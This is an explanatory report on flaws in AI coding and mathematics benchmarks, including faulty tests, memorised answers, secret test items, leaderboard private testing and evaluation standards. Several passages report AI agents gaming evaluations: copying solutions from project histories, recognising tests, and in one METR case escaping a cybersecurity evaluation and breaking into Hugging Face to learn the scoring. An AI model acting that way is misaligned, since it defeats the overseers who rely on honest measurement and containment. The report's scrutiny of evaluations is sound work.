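One item with overly strict tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make part of the tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name doesn't appear in the issue given to the model. A model could solve the problem with a differently named function and still fail, because the tests would stop with an error before checking its solution.

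One item, from the mathematics library SymPy, tests for requirements that its task description doesn't state. The original pull request fixed three separate issues, and its tests cover all three, but the model sees the description of only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% refers to 82 faulty items among the 138 audited. OpenAI had picked those 138 because o3 struggled with them, so the figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 items are 16.4% of the full 500, but that isn't an estimate of the overall share of faulty items either, because the audit did not cover the other 362. Those probably have fewer overly strict tests, since o3 usually passed them, but some may have tests that are too lenient.

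Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the items were faulty. They inspected 40 of the 85 items that none of the top five systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. Applying that 35% rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to items that only one or two systems had solved gives about 10%.

OpenAI's total is nearly three times the 6% figure because OpenAI examined a larger pool (138 items instead of 85) and found faults in a larger share of it (59% instead of 35%). The two differences contribute about equally. Six reviewers are more likely than two to notice a hidden requirement, so OpenAI's count seems the better guide to how many items have at least some material fault. It is less clear how many of the 82 are impossible, because OpenAI's description also includes items that are only "extremely difficult".

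If all 82 were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score of 80.9% was already close to that limit, so further gains could have come largely from guessing or remembering hidden requirements.

### Answers from memory

Some models remembered items from the benchmark. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that its researchers considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django item require a setting called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added a setting by that name around version 4.1, and guessed that the hidden tests would check for it.

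To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every item. GPT-5 had access to the gold patch and the tests, and it had 15 turns to draw out details of the item from each model. A judge model rated the responses, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the worst cases. All three models reproduced exact details of some items. Gemini 3 Flash, given only one item's identifier, reproduced details of the issue and its gold patch, including line numbers.

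This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the items in training. It doesn't show how many points memorization added to their scores, because OpenAI published selected transcripts without counting the contaminated items. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve items they had seen, but doesn't say how much more likely.

OpenAI anticipated the contamination, warning when it released the benchmark that models trained on internet text had probably seen the projects. Overly strict tests increased the advantage of having seen them. On the pylint item, a skilled model that has never seen the solution will probably use another function name and fail, while a weaker model that has memorized "get_annotation" may pass.

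### Would maintainers accept the patches?

A patch can also pass the tests even though the project wouldn't want it. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 patches that AI agents had written for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects. The patches covered 95 of the 500 items and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

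The maintainers reviewed each patch as they would a real contribution, and either accepted it or requested changes. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR told them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34%, for example, into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24 points lower than their scores from the tests, and maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

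METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human work. That rate is based on only 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap at roughly 17 to 30 points. The existence of a gap is therefore well established for these models and projects, but its size is uncertain.

The gap's meaning depends on why the maintainers objected. Some patches passed the tests even though they didn't fix the fault or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were never designed to check style, so passing this second group is a scoring error only if readers take the score as the share of issues for which a model can write an acceptable patch, as many seem to do.

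METR does not describe the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style complaints. A company whose engineers review an agent's patches and return them for revision could therefore get more useful work from it than the acceptance rate suggests, though this would take the engineers' time.

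The difference looks larger when measured by the length of task a model can handle. Based on the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but based on the maintainers' decisions, that length was about eight minutes. METR considers the direction of this result reliable but warns that the benchmark contains too few long tasks for precise estimates.

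### Too low on some items, too high on others

Overly strict tests lower a score and overly lenient ones raise it, so the total can look right even when many of the marks are wrong. Suppose that a model correctly fixes 350 of the 500 faults. If the tests reject 40 of those fixes and accept 55 faulty patches, the score is

(350 − 40 + 55) / 500 = 73%

This is only three percentage points above the true rate of 70%, although 95 items are marked incorrectly. If a second model also fixed 350 faults but had memorized enough function names to lose only ten items to strict tests, it would score 79% and appear to be better at programming.

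METR found little sign of overly strict tests. Maintainers also reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 items, and found only one item where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is compatible with OpenAI's count of 82 faulty items, which measures something different, because an item with an unfair test can still receive a bad patch that deserves to fail. METR also didn't choose the 31 patches at random, and 27 items are too few to rule out a rate as high as 18%.

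The evaluator's own software can lower scores as well. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, records a major upgrade in February 2026 to the scaffold, the agents' environments and the limits on how much text they could process. When Epoch AI retested important models, their scores improved significantly. METR had used patches from the older set-up, and it thinks that set-up lowered the scores from tests and from maintainers about equally.

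Epoch AI discloses more about its procedure than most evaluators do. It blocks internet access, deletes the later history of each project so that agents can't look up the fix, and leaves out 16 items that don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI and Anthropic also left items out, using 477 for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These exclusions probably matter little. Epoch AI calculates that dropping its 16 items would move GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, and that the largest possible effect on any model is 3.2 points. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

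### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the new benchmark has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. It covers more languages than SWE-bench Verified, and its tasks are designed to be longer. But its creators also took the tasks from the history of existing projects, so it was open to the same faults.

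The recommendation lasted five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers classified 249 as broken (34.1%).

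Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, the audit found misleading instructions and tests so lenient that incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers identified lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so the true number of faulty tasks may be higher.

Top scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task except those with lenient tests were impossible, no model could score above about 77% by the agents' count or 75% by the engineers' count. The top score exceeds both limits, so models must have passed some tasks that OpenAI considers broken. They may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirements, or the tasks may be less broken than the labels suggest.

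There is some evidence that models have memorised parts of SWE-Bench Pro. In February, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch from memory. But Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it attached a warning about memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and that Anthropic published a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

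OpenAI retracted its recommendation without naming a replacement. It called instead for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models.

### FrontierCode 2.0

FrontierCode is one attempt at this, made by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The first version, released in June 2026, had 150 tasks from 36 projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task.

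The grading combines several methods:

| Question | How Cognition checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the names and wording in the patch |
| Does it break other code or fail the project's routine checks? | Automated commands |
| Are the agent's own tests useful? | They must fail on the original, faulty code |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a judge model |
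| Is the code well written? | A judge model with written criteria |

Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the total weight carried by the criteria it meets. Each model attempts each task five times at every available level of reasoning effort, and Cognition reports the level with the best average.

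Adapting the tests addresses the pylint problem, because a correct solution no longer fails for using a different function name. It also means that a language model helps determine which tests the patch must pass, and that model could make a test too lenient.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) largely keeps this method. It draws on 55% more projects, which would make about 56, and adds categories such as security fixes. Its gold patches change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness, for example by requiring an agent to fix every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one.

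At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Scores fell partly because the tasks are harder and partly because the scoring rule is stricter, with 43% more blockers. If a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each blocker, it will pass all of them 48% of the time when there are seven and 35% when there are ten. The added blockers would lower scores even if the tasks were no harder, so scores aren't comparable between versions.

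Cognition deliberately grades unstated requirements to test whether an agent can work out what a user would want. These requirements can be hard to tell apart from the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified. In one published example from the first version, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocker because the lines could end up in different places if somebody later changed the function. This seems a reasonable objection in a code review, but whether it justifies a score of zero is more debatable.

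Readers can have that argument only about the examples Cognition publishes. Lu and colleagues explain that the company had no plans to release the tasks, to avoid contamination, although it invited other developers to have their models tested. Cognition discloses the types of check and how it combines them, but without the tasks, the criteria and their weights, outsiders can't recompute a score or judge whether the blockers are fair. FrontierCode has much more varied scenarios than SWE-bench Verified, but its scoring rule is much less transparent.

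Even the published evidence of accuracy is hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as a reduction in false positives (bad patches that pass) and in another as a reduction in all grading errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info". It also notes that Cognition runs models in different scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap between two models.

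Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's own coding model, SWE-2, with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and fell from third to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared on both versions. Cognition's decision to publish this result counts against the idea that it designed the new version to favour its own model. Kimi K3, the model SWE-2 was built from, lost about as many points, so the drop doesn't show that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks.

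### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra responds to this history by proposing the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Evaluators would publish every score with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the evaluator did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some items are cleaner than others, evaluators would also publish a separate score for those items. The rule would cover companies' internal benchmarks too.

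Much of this would take little work once an audit exists. OpenAI released its reviewers' annotations from 2024 but, as Ganhotra points out, not the labels for individual items from either of its 2026 audits. With a list of the 82 faulty items, anyone who had saved a model's results could have calculated a second score in minutes. The audits take more work, since six reviews of each of 138 items means at least 828 reviews. AI agents may reduce that work, since they found most of the problems that engineers found in SWE-Bench Pro.

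A second score could mislead readers, however, if auditors looked only at failures. For a model that passes 400 of the 500 items, including 12 of the 82 faulty ones, removing the faulty items would raise the score from 80% to 93% (388/418). Any lenient tests among the other items would remain, so the "clean" score might be less accurate than the original. Auditors should therefore check a random sample of passes as well as failures, and the audit trail should state how they chose items.

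The trail should also show how much the reviewers agreed. The two counts for SWE-Bench Pro differ by 49 tasks, which a single list of "broken" tasks would not show.

Saved records of what each agent did would make such audits easier. After people found cheating on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, its *Leaderboard integrity update* required anyone submitting results to include these records for every successful attempt. An attempt now scores zero if the agent found the solution online. These rules focus on checking passes, which OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified left out.

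Ganhotra's list concentrates on faulty items and leaks and doesn't address the mix of items. SWE-bench Verified could have met every requirement on the list and still taken nearly half its items from Django. A table of items by project, language and type of work would fill this gap and take almost no effort to produce.

The rule would be hardest to enforce for internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE but, according to Ganhotra, disclosed nothing about what the test contains or how anyone had checked it. An audit trail would at least give readers specific claims to question. But if OpenAI wrote the trail and kept the test items private, readers would still have to trust those claims unless an outside auditor could see the test.

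## Reasons to keep test items and scoring rules secret

Cognition keeps its FrontierCode tasks private so that they don't end up in models' training data. Evaluators have three other common reasons for secrecy: developers can optimise for a published rule, some items contain dangerous knowledge, and some data are private or commercially valuable. All four reasons can justify hiding test items, but rarely the whole scoring rule.

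### What each reason justifies hiding

The strongest reason to hide test items is to prevent contamination. Bansal and Maini point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the mathematics benchmark MATH came from American contests available online and that MMLU came from practice exams, so a model trained on the web could hardly avoid them. SWE-bench Verified had the same problem. But contamination is a reason to hide only the questions and reference answers, because reading how an evaluator treats timeouts won't make a model any better at mathematics.

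Hiding items doesn't fully prevent contamination. An evaluator who tests a model through a company's API sends that company every question, and outsiders can't check whether the company keeps them.

The worry about optimisation comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Gasser et al. (2026) argue in *AI's Measurement Trap* that AI makes this problem worse, partly because models can now recognise an evaluation and work out its purpose.

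The harm from publishing a scoring rule depends on what the rule rewards. If the only way to earn a point is to give the correct number, a developer who optimises for the rule will mostly produce a model that gets more answers right. Publishing does more harm when the rule rewards something easier than the real goal. For example, if a judge model gives higher scores to long responses, a developer who knew this could train a model to pad its answers. Keeping the judge's instructions secret would make that harder, but the judge would still overrate long answers, and a developer could discover this by submitting several versions of a model and comparing their scores.

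This is a reasonable case for withholding some details, such as the judge's exact prompt, until a round of testing is over. It isn't a reason to withhold how the evaluator counts refusals, errors and repeated attempts.

Models may also try to discover a hidden scoring rule. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Publishing the rule might have removed that incentive, but it might also have helped the agents score well without doing the task, so the finding alone doesn't support either full disclosure or full secrecy.

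The line between test items and scoring rule is less clear when a benchmark tests dangerous knowledge. If it asks how to fix problems in growing a dangerous virus, for example, the reference answers would be a troubleshooting guide, and so would a list of steps that earn partial credit. The evaluator should hide both but can still disclose the rest of the rule, including how it counts refusals. That detail is especially important here, because without it readers can't tell whether a low score means the model lacks the knowledge or declines to share it.

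Private data, such as medical records, also justify keeping test items secret, but seldom the scoring rules, since a hospital can explain how it scores a diagnosis without revealing anything about a patient. Commercial value is a weaker reason for secrecy. A company that has spent a lot on its test items is entitled to keep them secret, but that spending doesn't give anyone else a reason to trust the score.

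### NIST's blind tests

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps test items secret but shares the metrics. According to NIST (2026), data providers supply an original dataset that others can't access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST scores them all on the same data with the same metrics.

The programme began with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from a single model. NIST plans four phases of growth and eventually aims to have hundreds of tests. According to NIST's *FAQs*, each task will have its own specification document, and NIST will protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. A public leaderboard will list each model's name, dataset, task, metric, score and margin of uncertainty.

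This arrangement handles contamination and private data well. If NIST runs the submitted models on its own computers, the questions never reach the developers' servers. The common metrics also remove many of the mismatches that make scores from different evaluators hard to compare.

Outsiders still can't see how varied the items are. A genomics dataset might contain 2,000 images from 2,000 patients or from only 20. By the design effect formula, the images from 20 patients could provide far less evidence. NIST could disclose the number of patients without releasing any images. It does warn that results on its small collection of tasks may not carry over to new data and tasks.

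Another gap is that data providers know their own items. A company that supplied a dataset and also entered a model would have an advantage, or at least appear to. NIST's list of what the leaderboard will show doesn't include who supplied the data, though this would be easy to add.

Another US government programme is far more secretive. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favours limited government, objected in August that a federal framework for evaluating leading models would hide its criteria, the companies it covers and the reasoning behind its decisions. The government later handed over 132 pages of records in response to a request from the group Protect Democracy, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. Cato and Marcus are both critics of the policy. Even so, while national security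 may justify hiding questions about cyberattacks, it is hard to see how it could justify hiding every criterion for passing.

### FrontierMath and who had the answers

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI has mostly kept private. When it appeared in November 2024, some people inferred from this that no AI company had the problems. An online discussion from January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, quotes a news article that said the problems were unpublished "so that AI companies can't train against it".

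OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing as a holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

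Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Even then, it disclosed the partnership without explaining who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch AI acknowledged in the online discussion that it had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

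OpenAI said it hadn't used the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3, and Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. These disclosures don't show that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using the problems to choose between versions of a model, and outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI had done this. Competitors couldn't do the same, so keeping the problems secret made the benchmark less fair to them than full publication would have.

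The holdout set is a sensible remedy, though a limited one. If a model scores much better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the other 50, that is a sign of contamination. For a model that scores around 25%, however, the standard error of the difference is

√[0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)] ≈ 6.7 percentage points

so the gap would have to be about 13 points to be statistically significant. OpenAI also receives the text of the 50 problems, which it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve.

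FrontierMath also shows how long errors in private items can go undetected. In January 2026, Epoch AI found two faulty problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one had a grading fault and the other a mistake in the question, and that both had affected published scores. In May, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on June 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed across all four tiers.

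Those 147 problems make up 42% of the benchmark, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcements. The models' rankings stayed broadly similar after the corrections, but their scores rose, so the old scores had understated how much mathematics the models could do.

Publishing the problems might not have exposed the errors sooner, since SWE-bench Verified's faults also took a long time to find even though its items were public. But outsiders such as Brand and Denain could look for those faults without OpenAI's help, while readers had to wait for Epoch AI or OpenAI to check FrontierMath. Epoch AI deserves credit for publishing such an embarrassing result, which another evaluator might have corrected quietly or not at all.

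### Private testing at LMArena

A leaderboard can use fresh items and a public rule and still hide something important. On Chatbot Arena, which the organisation LMArena runs, users enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, then, ignoring ties,

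chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means just under 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that a few developers were privately testing many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and publishing a rating only for the version they chose to release. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google between January and March, but found none from academic laboratories.

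The best of many ratings tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest rating probably includes a random error in its favor. If the errors are normally distributed, the best of ten ratings will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of 27 about 2. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is 15 and 20 points.

The researchers tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who submits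 two copies can keep the higher score.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation is hard to use because their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the released model.

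LMArena is right that new votes gradually correct a lucky rating. But versions of a model also differ in ways that voters notice, and more votes don't remove the advantage of choosing the version voters prefer. LMArena thinks this choice is good because it helps developers find their best model, which is true if voters want the same things as the people who will use the model. If they don't, a developer with 27 attempts can still pick the version that best suits voters, which gives it an advantage over a developer who has one attempt and must guess what voters like.

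Access to the data was also unequal. By the researchers' estimates, Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. LMArena disputed a figure of about 9% for open-source models and gave 40.9% as the share for all open models. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

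A developer that runs its own model for Chatbot Arena sees every prompt the model receives, which gives it valuable data. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a model instead of human voters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the data help with similar prompts, but it doesn't show how much a model's rating on the site would rise.

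LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer can test as many versions as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It promised to state the rule on multiple versions explicitly. It also promised that if a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, it will label the rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to set a strict limit, such as three versions at a time, and to publish every result permanently. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

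The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena skipped the central issue in its first replies, that companies could try dozens of versions and leave the weaker scores unpublished. In its longer response, LMArena discusses the statistics but keeps its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models. None of the four reasons for secrecy requires hiding the number of attempts. The site could print "27 versions tested" beside a rating without revealing anything else about the unreleased models.

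### Evaluators with customers

Secrecy also makes conflicts of interest harder to spot. Scale AI, for example, runs private leaderboards and also sells training data. Its customers have included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it ranks. Bansal and Maini worry that a company in this position might write tests that suit its clients, or that its human graders might prefer the style they had taught those clients' models.

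The researchers simulated the milder, unintentional version of the problem. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the experts at two rival companies, and each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers, then had both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the two copies' responses to 805 new requests.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
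|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

Each judge favored the copy trained on its own answers more than the other judge did. The paper reports "self-bias" figures of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both come from the same difference of 93 votes, divided by different totals. The judges disagreed in the direction the researchers feared, but the experiment can't show how biased either one was because there was no neutral judge for comparison. Human experts may also behave differently from language models.

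Bansal and Maini say they see no such effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. They propose that private evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to model developers, which would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath without releasing any problems.

### Between full secrecy and full disclosure

Evaluators can protect their items and still let outsiders check part of their work. Four arrangements are common or easy to adopt, and they can be combined:

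| Arrangement | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public rule, hidden items | Whether the rule rewards the right things | The variety and correctness of the items, who has seen them, and whether the evaluator followed the rule |
| Released sample | The style of the items and, if the sample is random, roughly how many are faulty or repetitive | Rare kinds of item, and whether the sample really is random |
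| Regularly replaced items | Past scores, once the old items and the models' outputs are public | Current scores, and whether each round is equally difficult |
| Inspection by an independent body | The inspector's published findings | The inspector's skill, independence and freedom to report problems |

Evaluators should at least publish their scoring rule, because doing so has few drawbacks. Releasing a small random sample of items too can reveal widespread errors. If 42% of a benchmark's items are faulty, as in the first version of FrontierMath, a random sample of ten will include at least one faulty item 99.6% of the time (1 − 0.58¹⁰). Somebody still has to notice the fault, which is difficult with research-level mathematics. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected one of the few FrontierMath problems it had published. Small samples are worse at showing variety. If a kind of situation makes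 up 5% of the items, a sample of ten will miss it about 60% of the time. Evaluators can show that variety by publishing the number of items of each kind.

Replacing the items regularly allows the fullest check, but only after a delay. An evaluator can publish a digital fingerprint of the items before a round begins, then release the items when it ends. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the evaluator didn't change the items during the round. New items are expensive to write, especially for benchmarks with tasks as elaborate as FrontierCode's. A new set may also be easier than the old one, which can make models appear to have improved.

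Inspection suits items that an evaluator can never release, such as those containing dangerous knowledge or medical records. The inspector could work in a secure enclave, a locked-down computer system where people can analyse private material but can't take copies away. On the website of AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies, Carly Tryens calls this a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing" (quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, and says it took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind.

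As Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) says in its title, an inspector's access proves little by itself. Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 private items and an inspector has time to read only 50. If the evaluator picks the 50, the inspector learns nothing about the rest. If the inspector picks them at random and finds no faults, up to about 350 of the 5,000 could still be faulty. And if the evaluator can block the inspector's report, readers can't tell from the lack of a report whether the items were good or bad. Access becomes evidence through a published account of what the inspector asked for, saw, tested and found, including any requests the evaluator refused.

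The inspector may also need access to more than the benchmark. Reading FrontierMath's problems would show whether they were correct, but only OpenAI's training data and development records could show whether OpenAI had used them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that safety evaluators need the same access as employees, because evaluators who see only the finished model will miss problems that arise during development, as the Hugging Face break-in did. Apollo Research is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from this recommendation, but the FrontierMath dispute supports it, since checking only the finished model couldn't have settled that dispute.

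## Standards for choosing scenarios and reporting scores

An inspector with full access to a benchmark still needs a standard to judge it by. Government bodies and researchers proposed several in 2026. Most cover how to run a test and report its score, and few detail where the scenarios should come from.

### From six uses of AI in banking to 107 scenarios

*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, May 2026), by researchers at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, presents the most detailed method for choosing scenarios. The method starts from work that organisations already do, or plan to do, with AI. A language model expands this into scenarios, which people then check.

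Experts first describe each use of AI on a worksheet with six parts:

- **Use case:** the business need that the AI system should meet.
- **Sector:** the industry, such as healthcare or financial services.
- **Users:** the people who operate the system, such as loan officers, and the people it affects, such as loan applicants.
- **Intended outcomes:** what the users and the organisation hope to achieve.
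- **Expected impacts:** benefits and opportunities, but also costs and risks.
- **Metrics:** how the organisation would judge whether the system works.

After trying the worksheet with experts in healthcare, content moderation and intelligence analysis, the researchers used it to interview 17 experts from the US financial sector. They met two to four people from one organisation at a time, usually for an hour, and asked about the top AI uses those people were free to discuss. The interviews produced six use cases: cyber defence, developer productivity, investigating financial crime, reporting suspicious activity to the authorities, writing credit memos (which support lending decisions) and helping call centre staff.

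The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4 expand the use cases in three stages. For cyber defence, the model received the name of the use case, the sector, and the benefits and risks that the experts had mentioned. In the first stage, it wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions for 16 scenarios, ranging from sorting phishing emails to checking the security of suppliers. In "malware analysis and sandboxing", for example, an AI system examines suspicious files and links in an isolated environment and decides whether they are malicious. The researchers checked that every title was realistic and distinct before continuing.

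In the second stage, the model added each scenario's users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and metrics, using NIST's list of generative AI risks as a guide. In the third, it wrote an objective for red teamers, who try to make a system fail, and a short story about someone using the system. For the malware scenario, a suitable objective might be to get the system to label a dangerous file as safe.

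The researchers reviewed the output and revised their prompts after each stage, and two of them checked all 107 scenarios. Reviewing each stage is sensible because later stages could otherwise add a full set of plausible users, risks and metrics to an unrealistic title.

The method makes it much easier to see where scenarios came from, but it doesn't show that they represent the financial sector. All six use cases are internal. The experts stressed that the industry "can't get it wrong" with customers, which may be why none of them described a system that customers use directly. Some experts came from the country's largest financial institutions, and several said that smaller ones may depend more on outside suppliers. Choong and colleagues call the use cases illustrative and don't claim they cover the sector.

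The researchers chose to write similar numbers of scenarios for each of the six use cases. By the formula 1/Σp², where p is each use case's share of the scenarios, this gives about 5.9 effective use cases. The even spread may not reflect how banks use AI, since they may use it far more for programming than for credit memos.

Within each use case, most of the variety comes from the language model, and some scenarios overlap. For example, "insider threat behavioral analysis" appears under cyber defence and "insider threat detection" under financial crime. Reporting suspicious activity is a separate use case, but improving those reports is also a scenario under financial crime. Measuring how similar the scenarios are would have helped show how many distinct situations the 107 titles cover.

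The paper doesn't test any models, so nobody has yet shown that the method changes a model's results. The researchers also haven't formally tested their rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready to use. A useful experiment would be to give some red teamers these scenarios and others only the six use cases, then compare how many different failures each group finds in the same time.

The method also leaves scoring largely unspecified. A scenario may list "analyst time saved" as a metric without stating how to measure it or how much would count as success.

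NIST is drafting another method, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, for organisations that want to build their own tests. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it has four stages and starts from the organisation's objectives. The comment period ran until October 6.

### Rules for running tests and reporting scores

Many evaluators use benchmarks that somebody else built. Two documents from 2026 advise them on how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the result. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft of NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide mainly for technical staff. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators.

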